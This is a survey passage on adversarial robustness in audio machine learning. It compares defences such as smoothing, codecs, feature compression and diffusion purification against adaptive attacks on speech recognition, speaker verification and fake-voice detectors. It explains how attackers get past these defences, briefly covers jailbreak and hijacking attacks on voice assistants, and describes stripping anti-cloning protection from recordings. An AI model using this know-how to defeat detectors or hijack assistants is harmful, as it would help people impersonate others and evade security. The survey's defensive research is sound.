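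The targeted attack hid its perturbation beneath louder sounds. Without a defence, the two recognisers got only 5% and 4% of the attacker's target words wrong. Smoothing raised this error rate to 87% on DeepSpeech2 but only 26% on the Transformer. Even with smoothing, both recognisers missed almost all the words actually spoken.

In tests by Żelasko and colleagues, smoothing worked better on the older recogniser, DeepSpeech2, than on the Transformer, but the loudness of the attacks may explain this as well as the recognisers' designs do. To make the attacks work on the undefended models, they set the starting limit at 0.01 for DeepSpeech2 and 0.75 for the Transformer, so the attack on the Transformer could be far louder. Olivier and Raj also criticised these tests because the attacks did not adapt to the noise.

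The defence raised the Transformer's error rate on ordinary speech from 4.4% to 5.6%, a smaller increase than DeepSpeech2's, which went from 10.9% to 14.7%. Żelasko and colleagues got better results, against attackers who did not know about the extra step, by using a neural network to regenerate the speech from a mel spectrogram, much as WaveGuard's mel inversion does. Also adding noise before recognition brought no clear further benefit and made ordinary transcription worse.

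Smoothing can appear to protect a recogniser against a short attack but fail against a longer one that is allowed larger changes. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) smoothed a stronger recogniser, a Conformer, with very quiet noise (σ = 0.001) and let the attackers adapt to each defence. When the attack ran for seven steps and could change each sample by at most 0.001, the error rate was 26% without smoothing and 10% with it. With 500 steps and a limit of 0.01, the error rate was about 100% either way, and the smoothed recogniser's output was closer to the attacker's phrase, with 16% of the target words wrong compared with 41% for the undefended recogniser.

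Noise ten times stronger might have done better, so this doesn't refute Olivier and Raj's results. But it does suggest caution about any defence tested only with short attacks, including Olivier and Raj's 50-step untargeted attack. Joshi and colleagues had much more success by training a speech-cleaning network on fresh attacks against the whole system. With this network added to the same quiet noise, the error rate under the same 500-step attack fell to 25%, and the attack never produced the attacker's phrase.

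Whisper should be a good candidate for smoothing because it copes well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, first showed that this strength doesn't protect it from attacks. The largest Whisper model made 33% errors when random noise was as strong as the speech, but 45% when an optimised perturbation was 35 decibels weaker than the speech. They then smoothed the much smaller base model:

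| Noise level | Ordinary speech | Untargeted attack, 40 dB | Untargeted attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Smoothing removed more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled those on ordinary speech. More noise made every result worse. Olivier and Raj call smoothing "not a silver bullet" and expect larger Whisper models to do better, which is plausible because those models handle noise much better. They describe the test as brief and don't mention averaging gradients over the noise, so an adaptive attacker who did so might have raised the error rates further.

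In speaker recognition, smoothing also depends on how the system was trained. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that when the system had not been trained on Gaussian noise, stronger smoothing noise lowered its accuracy under a simple one-step attack, perhaps because the noise and the perturbation together were too loud for it. Training on Gaussian noise made the defence more effective.

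### Measured certificates since 2025

Researchers have since computed certificates for audio, but for tasks with a fixed list of answers. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) computes them for systems that identify which enrolled person is speaking. Such a system turns each recording into a vector and picks the person whose stored vector is nearest. The smoothed version averages the vectors of up to 100,000 noisy copies of the recording, and the certified radius depends on how much closer this average is to the nearest person's vector than to the second nearest.

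Processing one recording took about 30 seconds on one model and 120 on another. The certified radii were tiny. At the standard setting, with σ = 0.01 and three-second recordings, the graphs of certified accuracy stop at a radius of about 0.004. A perturbation of that size is 69 decibels below speech with an average amplitude of 0.05. Real attacks needed much larger perturbations than the certificates covered, though Korzh and colleagues point out that stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

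The guarantee applies to one recording and does not carry over to a second recording of the same person, so it does not help a system that asks people to repeat themselves. It also does not cover synthetic imitations of a voice or speaker verification, where the system decides whether two recordings come from the same person.

Spotting single keywords is easier, but even there the certificates cover only very quiet perturbations. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a small network with 12 possible answers, using 10,000 noisy copies of each one-second clip. At every noise level, the network answered correctly with some certified radius on about 92% of clips. The typical certificate covered perturbations 84 decibels below the speech when the added noise was weakest and 66 decibels below when it was strongest.

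Those typical radii are all 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can certify at the 0.1% error level Park and colleagues chose. So for at least half of the certified clips, all 10,000 copies must have given the same answer, and the number of copies limited the radius, not the network. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 3.8σ, a gain of about 1.5 decibels.

Only stronger noise can make the certificate much larger. Park and colleagues scaled their recordings to an average amplitude of 1, so even their strongest noise was 34 decibels below the speech. Raising the noise to Olivier and Raj's lower level, relative to the speech, would extend the certificate to about 46 decibels, provided the network's output stayed consistent.

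Park and colleagues' main point is that a radius means little until one knows what was smoothed. They give three reasons:

- The same radius covers a relatively larger perturbation in a quiet recording than in a loud one. At the same σ, keyword clips and environmental sounds had the same typical radius, but the corresponding signal-to-noise ratios were 84 and 91 decibels.
- Noise can go into the waveform or into the frequency features that the network computes from it. On environmental sounds, adding it to the features gave certificates for 68.4% of clips instead of 65.5%. But those certificates cover changes to the features, and nobody can simply translate them into a limit on changes to the sound.
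- Many systems clip or rescale a recording after the noise goes in. The certificate then belongs to the whole system, including that step. Clipping reduced the share of keyword clips with a certificate from 92% to 80%.

Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, offer a different kind of guarantee for synthetic-voice detectors. They sample many random changes to a recording, or many outputs of a speech generator, and calculate an upper limit on how often the detector errs on such inputs. This method suits everyday distortions and speech generators that an evaluator can sample from. It offers little assurance against an attacker who searches for a single input that the detector gets wrong, because a perturbation that almost never occurs by chance barely affects the average error rate.

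*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and the audio results fit that view. Certificates exist for keyword and speaker recognition, but they cover only perturbations far smaller than those in most attacks. For full transcripts, the evidence is still limited to error rates under particular attacks.

### From transcripts to free answers

Voting is harder with audio language models, because ROVER can line up 16 transcripts of the same sentence but not 16 differently worded answers to a question. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes two ways round this from work on text language models.

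The first is to label each response and vote on the labels. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a request and gets a response to each. A judge sorts the responses into two groups, such as refusals and harmful compliance, and the system returns a random response from the larger group. This reduces the vote to two labels, much as Olivier and Raj did with their threshold.

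The second approach is to vote while the model is generating its response. *Smoothed Embeddings* makes several noisy copies of the vectors that represent the request, runs the model on them in parallel and combines the resulting choices of the next token. All the copies then continue from the same text, so their responses cannot diverge. To limit the extra computation, the method has a setting for how much of the beginning of the response to smooth.

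Both methods should carry over to models that take sound as input, since the noise can be added to the recording or to the vectors the encoder produces. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (September 2026) is the most direct attempt at this, and concerns voice assistants that listen and speak at the same time. The attacker hides a perturbation beneath the user's speech, digitally or through a loudspeaker, to hijack, silence or jailbreak the assistant. The defence adds noise to the compressed internal representation of the sound, and one version comes with a certificate.

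Park and colleagues' second point is that a certificate for the internal representation covers only changes to that representation, and an encoder may turn a tiny change in the sound into a large change in its vectors. The guarantee extends to the sound only if there is a known limit on how much the encoder can magnify a change. Earlier work on images used encoders specially built to have such a limit, but the encoders in most speech models have no known limit.

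## Twenty-two transformations tested on speaker recognition

A speaker recogniser identifies who is speaking rather than what they say. It outputs either a name or a decision to accept or reject a claimed identity. To do this, it represents the recording as a vector and scores it against the vectors stored when people enrolled.

Speaker recognisers may be easier to attack than transcription systems. Hussain and colleagues argued that transcripts are hard to attack because the attacker has to control every letter, but an attack on a speaker recogniser only has to push one score past a threshold or put any wrong name at the top of the list.

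Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 22 input transformations on speaker recognition systems in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. They found that adaptive white-box attackers could get past nearly all of them, but one became much more useful when the recogniser was also trained on adversarial audio.

### The transformations and the test

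The transformations fall into four groups:

- **Time domain (4).** Quantisation uses multiples of 512. Another transformation adds random noise 16 decibels below the speech. The other two smooth the waveform by replacing each sample with the average or the median of its neighbours.
- **Frequency domain (3).** Resampling goes down to 45% of the original rate. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a band-pass filter removes very low ones as well.
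- **Speech compression (7).** These are Opus, Speex, AMR, and two versions each of AAC and MP3. One version uses a constant bit rate, and the other varies the rate to preserve quality.
- **Feature level (8).** These are versions of feature compression, the researchers' own method, which changes the recogniser's description of the sound instead of the waveform.

Feature compression groups similar frames in the recogniser and replaces each group with its average. In the most successful version, 100 frames become 20. This would ruin a transcript, but speaker recognition can tolerate it because a voice keeps much of its character from one frame to the next. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result differs on every run. There are eight versions, with each of two grouping algorithms applied at four different points in the recogniser's processing. Of the 22 transformations,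 only these eight and the added noise are random.

The main test used an older statistical recogniser from the Kaldi toolkit, with ten enrolled speakers and 100 LibriSpeech recordings of each. Without a defence, it identified the right speaker 99.8% of the time. The seven attacks, four white-box and three black-box, were all untargeted, so any wrong identification counted as a success. Most were limited to changing each sample by 0.002, on a scale where the largest amplitude is 1, which put the perturbation about 31 decibels below the speech.

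### Results against unaware attackers

The table shows how often the recogniser identified the speaker correctly when attackers did not know about the defence. The gradient attack took 100 steps. The black-box attack, FAKEBOB, estimates gradients from the recogniser's scores.

| Transformation | Ordinary speech | Gradient attack | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 81.2% | 95.4% |
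| Quantisation | 86.8% | 67.2% | 91.3% |
| Median smoothing | 83.9% | 24.5% | 71.5% |
| Average smoothing | 98.1% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Resampling | 91.8% | 0.2% | 67.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0% | 54.3% |
| Band-pass filter | 91.0% | 0% | 58.5% |
| Opus | 88.6% | 23.3% | 87.5% |
| Speex | 93.8% | 21.8% | 87.9% |
| AMR | 96.8% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| AAC, constant rate | 92.7% | 2.7% | 76.4% |
| MP3, constant rate | 96.4% | 0% | 71.1% |
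| AAC, variable rate | 99.8% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MP3, variable rate | 99.6% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Feature compression, best version | 94.0% | 20.8% | 85.5% |

Adding noise protected the recogniser best but lowered its accuracy on ordinary speech by more than 10 percentage points. Variable-rate compression barely reduced accuracy on ordinary speech but gave no protection against the gradient attack. With noise and quantisation, the recogniser did better under FAKEBOB than on ordinary speech, which is odd and is a reason not to read much into small differences.

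Many transformations stopped only attacks that had barely succeeded. One white-box attack has a setting for how far to continue after the recogniser first misidentifies the speaker. When the attack stopped immediately, with a perturbation 53 decibels below the speech, every transformation restored accuracy to at least 77%. When it continued until the perturbation was 30 decibels below, accuracy fell to zero with average smoothing, the low-pass filter and both variable-rate codecs, but was still 78.5% with added noise. This fits the idea that fragile examples lie close to a decision boundary. It also means that an attacker can defeat several of these defences without knowing they exist.

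### Results against adaptive attackers

Chen and colleagues then gave the attackers full knowledge of each transformation. The attackers used exact gradients where they could. They replaced quantisation and compression with a stand-in that returns its input unchanged, and averaged over many draws for the random transformations.

The white-box attacks bypassed the smoothing and filtering methods, quantisation, variable-rate compression, added noise and feature compression. With variable-rate AAC, for example, accuracy fell by 70 points under the white-box attack that stops as soon as it succeeds, and the perturbation was at most 4 decibels louder than without a defence.

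Constant-rate compression seemed effective, because attacks using the simple stand-in did no better than unaware ones. But the attacker can still use the unaware attack, which had already reduced accuracy to between 0% and 23% with these five codecs. The researchers also attribute the lack of improvement to the stand-in, which is inaccurate because these codecs change the waveform too much. They suggest aligning the two waveforms in time or finding a better approximation. An attack with no loudness limit succeeded, with perturbations 18 to 20 decibels louder for MP3 and AAC. These were still about 33 to 35 decibels below the speech, or roughly a fiftieth of its amplitude, so defeating these codecs did not require an obvious perturbation.

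Randomness helped mainly against black-box attackers. FAKEBOB compares the scores of slightly different recordings to work out how to change the audio, and fresh randomness on each query obscures the differences between those scores. Constant-rate AAC, which is deterministic, lost 53 points when FAKEBOB was adapted to it, while added noise and feature compression remained effective. The researchers expect that other black-box methods, which have broken random image defences, might do better.

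White-box attackers could average gradients over a sample of the random choices instead of predicting them. Trying every choice is impossible, because feature compression can start from more than 10¹⁰⁷ different sets of frames for a one-second recording. The researchers also tried repeating each frame so that compression would restore the original sequence, but the frames came out in the wrong order, and this worked less well than averaging. They say that the 2021 *Study of Pre-processing Defenses* overestimated the protection from added noise because it did not handle the randomness properly.

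### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training generates attacks while the recogniser is learning and teaches it to answer them correctly. It looks for the model weights θ that make this quantity small:

average over recordings of [largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) for any allowed δ]

Here x is a recording, y is the correct speaker and δ is a perturbation within the loudness limit. In practice, a ten-step gradient attack approximates the worst δ. If a transformation is part of the recogniser during training, the model also learns to cope with the distortion it causes. A random transformation changes each recording differently every time, so the model trains on more varied examples.

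The Kaldi recogniser does not allow this kind of training, so Chen and colleagues used AudioNet, a small neural network, with 251 speakers and 2,887 test recordings. The attackers knew the defence and averaged over 50 draws for the random transformations. The last column shows results for the Kenansville attack, which deletes weak frequencies.

| Defence | Ordinary speech | Gradient attack | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
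|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 0% |
| With quantisation | 95.7% | 64.1% | 79.8% | 0.3% |
| With added noise | 95.6% | 59.2% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
| With average smoothing | 93.6% | 43.1% | 83.6% | 0% |
| With median smoothing | 92.8% | 44.1% | 76.4% | 0.2% |
| With resampling | 95.3% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 0.7% |
| With feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 39.9% |

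Adding smoothing or resampling to the trained model made it weaker against the gradient attack. Feature compression improved every result, including accuracy on ordinary speech. Only feature compression and added noise helped much against the Kenansville attack. The test excluded compression codecs because they don't provide the usable gradients that the training needs.

A more careful attack removed much of feature compression's advantage. On 1,000 of the recordings, the researchers tuned the step size and increased the number of draws per step until the attack stopped improving, at 275. Accuracy with feature compression fell to 60.6%, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training alone, so the gain was 13.6 points rather than the 32 implied by the table. They did not report an equally tuned result for added noise, so feature compression's lead over noise may also be smaller than it looks.

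The attack on feature compression needed 27,500 passes through the model (275 × 100) for each recording, compared with 100 without the compression. At a hundredth of a second per pass, that would take less than five minutes, which would hardly stop someone who has the model's weights. The extra loudness of the perturbation matters more. A different white-box attack succeeded almost every time with a perturbation 15.6 decibels below the speech, about a sixth of its amplitude. Against adversarial training alone, the same type of attack needed only a quieter perturbation, 37 decibels below the speech.

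The researchers released their code and adversarial recordings as a test platform, SpeakerGuard.

### Later tests on speaker verification

Most later tests concern verifying a claimed identity. They usually report the equal error rate, which is the value at which the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal.

*QFA2SR* (2023) retested all seven time-domain and frequency-domain transformations against perturbations made on other recognisers. Each one either failed to stop the attack or made the system much less accurate for enrolled speakers. Those that stopped the attack did so by lowering the attacker's score below the threshold, but they also lowered genuine speakers' scores.

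Bai, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, got results closer to the 2022 ones against attackers unaware of the defence. A gradient attack raised the equal error rate from 0.8% on ordinary speech to 91.7%. Average smoothing lowered this only to 88.9%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 3.7%, but raised the rate on ordinary speech to 2.3%. Median smoothing gave about 28% on both attacked and ordinary speech, so it had made the recogniser unreliable.

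Comparing a recording's scores before and after processing can work better than using the processing to clean it. In *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) passed each recording through a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a few discrete codes and rebuilds it, and flagged recordings whose score changed too much. The best of 15 codecs detected 98.3% of the loudest attacks and 83.3% of the quietest, with false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary recordings. When the same codec was used only to clean the loudest attacks, the equal error rate was still 40.8%. The researchers did not test an attacker who tried to keep the two scores close.

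Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, included such knowledge in their attacks on noise-based defences. They also trained a network to choose part of the noise for each recording, so that the recogniser would still match both ordinary and attacked speech to the right person. The rest of the noise stayed random. This resembles adversarial training, except that the recogniser itself does not change. These are the equal error rates under a 50-step gradient attack:

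| Defence | Ordinary speech | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 69.4% | – |
| Random noise | 3.0% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Learned noise, simply added | 4.3% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Learned noise, weighted mix, one step | 1.8% | 4.5% | 11.2% |
| Learned noise, weighted mix, two steps | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Adding plain noise seemed an almost perfect defence until the attacker prepared for it. The weighted mix of recording and learned noise did much better against a prepared attacker, though the attack may not have been the strongest possible. In the 2022 tests, attacks on a random defence kept improving until they averaged over hundreds of draws and used twice as many steps.

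When the researchers removed the random noise from the system, recordings made to fool the noisy version gave an equal error rate of only 2.4%. Since most of these attacks worked only with the noise, comparing the system's decisions with and without it might have caught them. An attacker who knew about the comparison would try to fool both versions at once, as the adaptive attackers of WaveGuard did.

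Attackers can also avoid fragile perturbations by synthesising the victim's voice. In a side experiment, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that the undefended recogniser accepted 96% of cloned voices as the person they imitated, and that the 22 transformations lowered this only to between 66% and 95%.

Such attacks no longer require a recording of the victim. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a usable voice from 50 similarity scores and fooled five recognisers in 62% to 92% of cases at their standard thresholds, and in 17% to 60% at stricter ones. They could not test the attack on commercial services because, by early 2025, the major providers had restricted or prohibited academic testing of their speaker verification systems.

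## Diffusion purification, which adds noise and regenerates the speech

Diffusion purification adds random noise to a recording, as the simplest defences for speaker recognition do, then uses a generative network to remove the noise in the hope that the perturbation disappears with it. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, the best-known version for audio. On spoken digits, AudioPure kept accuracy at 84% against attackers who knew the defence, while accuracy without a defence fell to 1%. The method came from image recognition, where the first robustness figures were also high until later attacks sharply reduced them.

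### How the model learns to remove noise

Training a diffusion model takes only ordinary recordings. The training program picks a recording x₀, some Gaussian noise ε and a step n between 1 and 200, and mixes the two signals:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε

The number ᾱₙ starts just below 1 and falls as n grows, so later steps contain less speech and more noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training minimises the average squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. The trained network can then denoise a recording by estimating the noise, subtracting part of it, and repeating at the next lower step.

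To create new sound, the model starts from pure noise and works through all 200 steps. AudioPure uses only the quietest few:

1. It mixes the incoming recording with the noise for a chosen step, normally step 3.
2. It runs the denoiser from that step down to zero.
3. It passes the result to the recogniser, which needs no retraining.

Under the model's published noise schedule, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at step 1, 0.024 at step 3 and 0.074 at step 10, where the largest amplitude is 1. The noise at step 1 therefore matches the lower noise level in Olivier and Raj's smoothing tests.

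The noise hides the perturbation but hardly shrinks it. In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculate that when a clean recording and its attacked version receive the same noise, the difference between them shrinks only by a factor of √ᾱₙ, which is 0.9997 at step 3. But the noise at that step is about twelve times as large as the biggest change the attacker could make to any sample in AudioPure's main test, so the denoiser has little chance of telling the perturbation from the noise.

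The perturbation can survive if there is too little noise to mask it. Too much noise also masks the details that separate one word from another, so the denoiser may regenerate a different word. Wu and colleagues proved that noisy attacked speech and noisy clean speech become statistically more alike as the noise increases, but the proof doesn't establish how much noise is enough.

### The spoken-digit test

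The main test used recordings of the digits zero to nine, each about a second long, and a classifier that works on spectrograms. The white-box attackers followed gradients through both the purifier and the classifier for 100 steps. One attack limited the change to each sample, and the other limited the total size of the perturbation. These are the shares of digits classified correctly:

| Defence | Ordinary speech | Per-sample limit | Total-size limit | FAKEBOB (black-box) |
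|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Average smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure did better than adversarial training against both white-box attacks, but worse against FAKEBOB and on ordinary speech. Four other smoothing and filtering methods did no better than average smoothing against the white-box attacks.

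The best amount of noise depended on how loud the attack was. The next table shows accuracy under a shorter attack of ten steps:

| Largest change to a sample | No purification | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 89% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 70% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

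The best step increased each time the attack doubled in loudness, but the defender has to choose a step without knowing how loud the next attack will be. At step 10, accuracy hardly depended on the attack, so the purification itself probably caused most of the errors there.

Results were weaker in two other tests. Purifying the spectrogram instead of the waveform gave only 49% accuracy under the 100-step attack with a total-size limit. On a dataset with four key phrases instead of ten digits, accuracy with AudioPure was 91% on ordinary speech and 61% under a ten-step attack.

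Wu and colleagues also combined the denoiser with randomised smoothing to get a certificate, using 100,000 noisy copies of each recording. With noise of σ = 0.5, the system's answers were correct and certified for 40% of recordings at a radius of 0.25, which is nearly the limit in their total-size attack. For a one-second clip with an average amplitude of 0.05, that radius is 28 decibels below the speech, so the certificate covers far louder perturbations than the keyword certificates of Park and colleagues. But the added noise in that example has ten times the amplitude of the speech, and even at a radius of zero the system got only 45% of recordings right. The certificate does not apply to the normal three-step AudioPure, whose 84% result comes only from testing.

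### From ten digits to whole sentences

A digit classifier has only ten possible answers, so a purified recording of "seven" can lose a lot of detail and still be closer to "seven" than to any other digit. Testing on digits can show that purification stops a perturbation from controlling the answer, but not that it preserves every word of a sentence. If each word came through correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-word sentence would come through intact only 74% of the time.

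Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested the same purifier on 900 Common Voice sentences with DeepSpeech. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, without adapting it to the purifier. These are the results for sentences of three to four seconds:

| Purification | Attacker's exact phrase | Character error rate, ordinary speech | Character error rate, attacked speech |
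|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 14% | 79% |
| Step 1 | 0.3% | 24% | 65% |
| Step 2 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Step 5 | 0% | 49% | 54% |

Kühne and colleagues describe this as a complete defence because the attacker's phrase never appeared from step 2 onwards. But it did not recover the user's command, as 60% of the characters were still wrong, and the error rate on ordinary speech had more than doubled.

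They also used the purifier as a consistency check, flagging a recording if its transcripts before and after purification differed in more than 57% of their characters. This caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of ordinary recordings. WaveGuard's simpler transformations had almost no false alarms against the same type of attack.

How much purification damages ordinary speech depends heavily on the recogniser. When Bai and colleagues ran Whisper on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rate was 3.9% without purification and 3.2% after one step of AudioPure, so a modern recogniser can evidently cope with that much noise. The test did not include attacks on Whisper, so it doesn't show whether one step would protect it.

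Guo and colleagues designed WavePurifier to restore longer commands. It divides the spectrogram into frequency bands, purifies each to a different degree, puts back the original phases and removes leftover noise. They report that it had lower error rates than seven existing defences on 300 adversarial recordings from three attacks. They assume that an attacker can use only limited computing resources on each recording, which may exclude the computationally intensive attacks that have been most effective against image purifiers.

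### How better attacks broke image purifiers

AudioPure adapts DiffPure, an image purifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the original DiffPure work reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

An attack on a purifier needs a gradient through every denoising step, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. DiffPure avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared this method with computing gradients directly through a shortened version of the denoising. Accuracy under attack was 74.4% with the adjoint method but 46.8% with the direct gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced accuracy to 46.9% with a different attack.

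The way researchers counted successful attacks also made the defence look stronger than it was. Purification is random, so an image that fails to fool the classifier once may succeed on the next try. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that judging an attack by a single try underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier code for computing gradients and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier on any of ten purified copies. By that stricter measure, DiffPure's accuracy was 17.2%.

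A majority vote over the ten copies raised accuracy to 39.5%. Kassis and colleagues then designed perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together, because random noise hides smooth changes less well than isolated ones. These perturbations reduced accuracy to about 3%, even with a vote over 128 copies. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% for two standard purifiers under this attack, although its own newer method held up much better.

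Kassis and colleagues explain that purification fails in this way because the denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attacker with its gradients can steer it into regenerating an image that the classifier gets wrong. Training the denoiser on ordinary data does not guarantee that it returns ordinary data when an attacker has designed its input. They expect speech purifiers to have the same weakness but tested only images.

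These results cast doubt on AudioPure's 84%, because Wu and colleagues also used the adjoint method. They found that more attack steps and more random draws barely changed the result, but neither check would reveal faulty gradients. AudioPure runs only three denoising steps, so the numerical error may be smaller than in DiffPure, and computing gradients directly should be feasible. Until someone repeats the digit test with direct gradients, 84% is best treated as an upper limit.

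### Retests on speaker verification and fake voices

Bai and colleagues come closest to a reassessment on audio, having tested AudioPure on speaker verification with and without its denoiser. Against attackers unaware of the defence, the equal error rate was 3.9% with one full step of AudioPure and 4.1% when the same noise was added but not removed. The denoiser takes nearly all the computing time but barely reduced the error rate.

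AudioPure barely cleaned the sound either. On a standard measure of distortion, where higher is better, its output scored 12.5 decibels and speech with plain noise scored 12.4. This is possibly because its formula adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step. When AudioPure runs for only one step, the fresh noise is as strong as the noise it started with.

The denoiser seemed much more useful against attackers who followed gradients through the whole system. Against these attackers, the equal error rate was 10.4% with AudioPure, a quarter of the rate with plain noise of the same strength. Perhaps the denoiser removes perturbations that noise alone cannot hide, or it may only make the gradients harder to follow, as it did in the early image tests. Bai and colleagues do not mention averaging over random draws, so their result fits either explanation.

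Purification poses an extra problem for synthetic-voice detectors because it can erase the faint traces that reveal a fake. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* addresses this with a consistency check. The system purifies each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. It applies strong purification only if the change exceeds a threshold.

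Against unaware attackers, the check flagged at least 90% of adversarial recordings on all three detectors tested. It flagged 2% and 5% of ordinary recordings on two of the detectors, but 24% on the third. On the AASIST detector, the attacks had raised the equal error rate to 47–62%, and the defence lowered it to 2–5%.

Attackers who included the check in their search kept most of their recordings just below the threshold, so the check flagged only about a third. The equal error rate on AASIST rose to 25%. Purifying every recording equally gave 26.7%, a difference of about two recordings in the 120 fakes tested. Rounding the samples gave 16.7%. On a second detector, the gated purifier had the lowest rate, at 13.3%.

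Even these adaptive figures may overstate the defence's robustness. The attack used only 20 steps with eight random draws each, and it computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. On DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured 81.5% accuracy under attack with that shortcut and 46.8% with direct gradients.

Attackers can also use purification. Some people add protective perturbations to recordings of their voice to stop cloning software from copying it. *De-AntiFake* (2025) found that existing purifiers remove much of this protection but distort the voice, and introduced a two-stage purifier that removes the protection more effectively.

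### The added time

Wu and colleagues timed AudioPure on one-second clips, using a high-end graphics card. Classification took 0.10 seconds without purification, 0.55 with one step, 1.02 with three and 2.68 with ten. The default of three steps adds about 0.9 seconds, which a user of a voice assistant would notice.

On a cheaper card, Kühne and colleagues measured 0.5 to 1.7 seconds for one purification step, with longer sentences taking more time. Their complete consistency check took 2.2 to 8.4 seconds, while DeepSpeech alone took 0.7 to 2.2 seconds.

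On newer hardware, Bai and colleagues needed 0.05 seconds of processing per second of speech for one step. A variant that chooses the amount of noise separately for each recording took about 1.1 seconds per second of speech and protected no better. *DualPure* (2024) aims for real-time use by disrupting the waveform first and then applying diffusion only to the frequency features. It reports robustness gains of about 6.3% against white-box attacks and 1.1% against black-box ones.

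The gated purifier for fake voices is much slower because it runs a large image model on the spectrogram. On average, an ordinary recording took 8 to 15 seconds and an adversarial one took 31 to 52 seconds. Voting over ten purified copies, which helped DiffPure, would multiply the purifier's computation by ten.

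## General limits of random and detecting defences

Diffusion purifiers, randomised smoothing and the dropout detector all make new random choices each time they process a recording, so a recording that fails to fool the system once may fool it on the next try. This weakness affects audio as much as images. Two other arguments from research on image classifiers also apply to audio, one about training a model to ignore random changes and one about what a reliable detector would imply. Speech systems only partly meet the assumptions behind these arguments.

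### Submitting the same recording again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who keeps submitting the same adversarial input until it works. The attacker needs no gradients or scores. They call the attacker's advantage the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

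Suppose a random defence stops a particular recording with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It then stops N tries in a row with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.95, a single try succeeds 5% of the time, but the defence stops all 20 of 20 tries with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For 100 tries, that probability falls to 0.6%.

A defence with fixed randomness draws its noise once and reuses it for every query. The same file always gets the same answer, so further tries gain nothing. Lucas and colleagues' comparison comes down to this:

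average of p(x)ᴺ ≤ average of p(x)

Here p(x) is the chance that the random defence handles input x correctly on one try. The left side is the defence's accuracy over N tries. The right side is the expected accuracy of a version that keeps one randomly chosen seed, the number that determines all the random choices.

The comparison holds only on average over inputs and seeds. Lucas and colleagues state it for each input separately, which is too strong. With an unlucky fixed seed, a particular recording gets through every time, whereas fresh noise would stop it on some tries.

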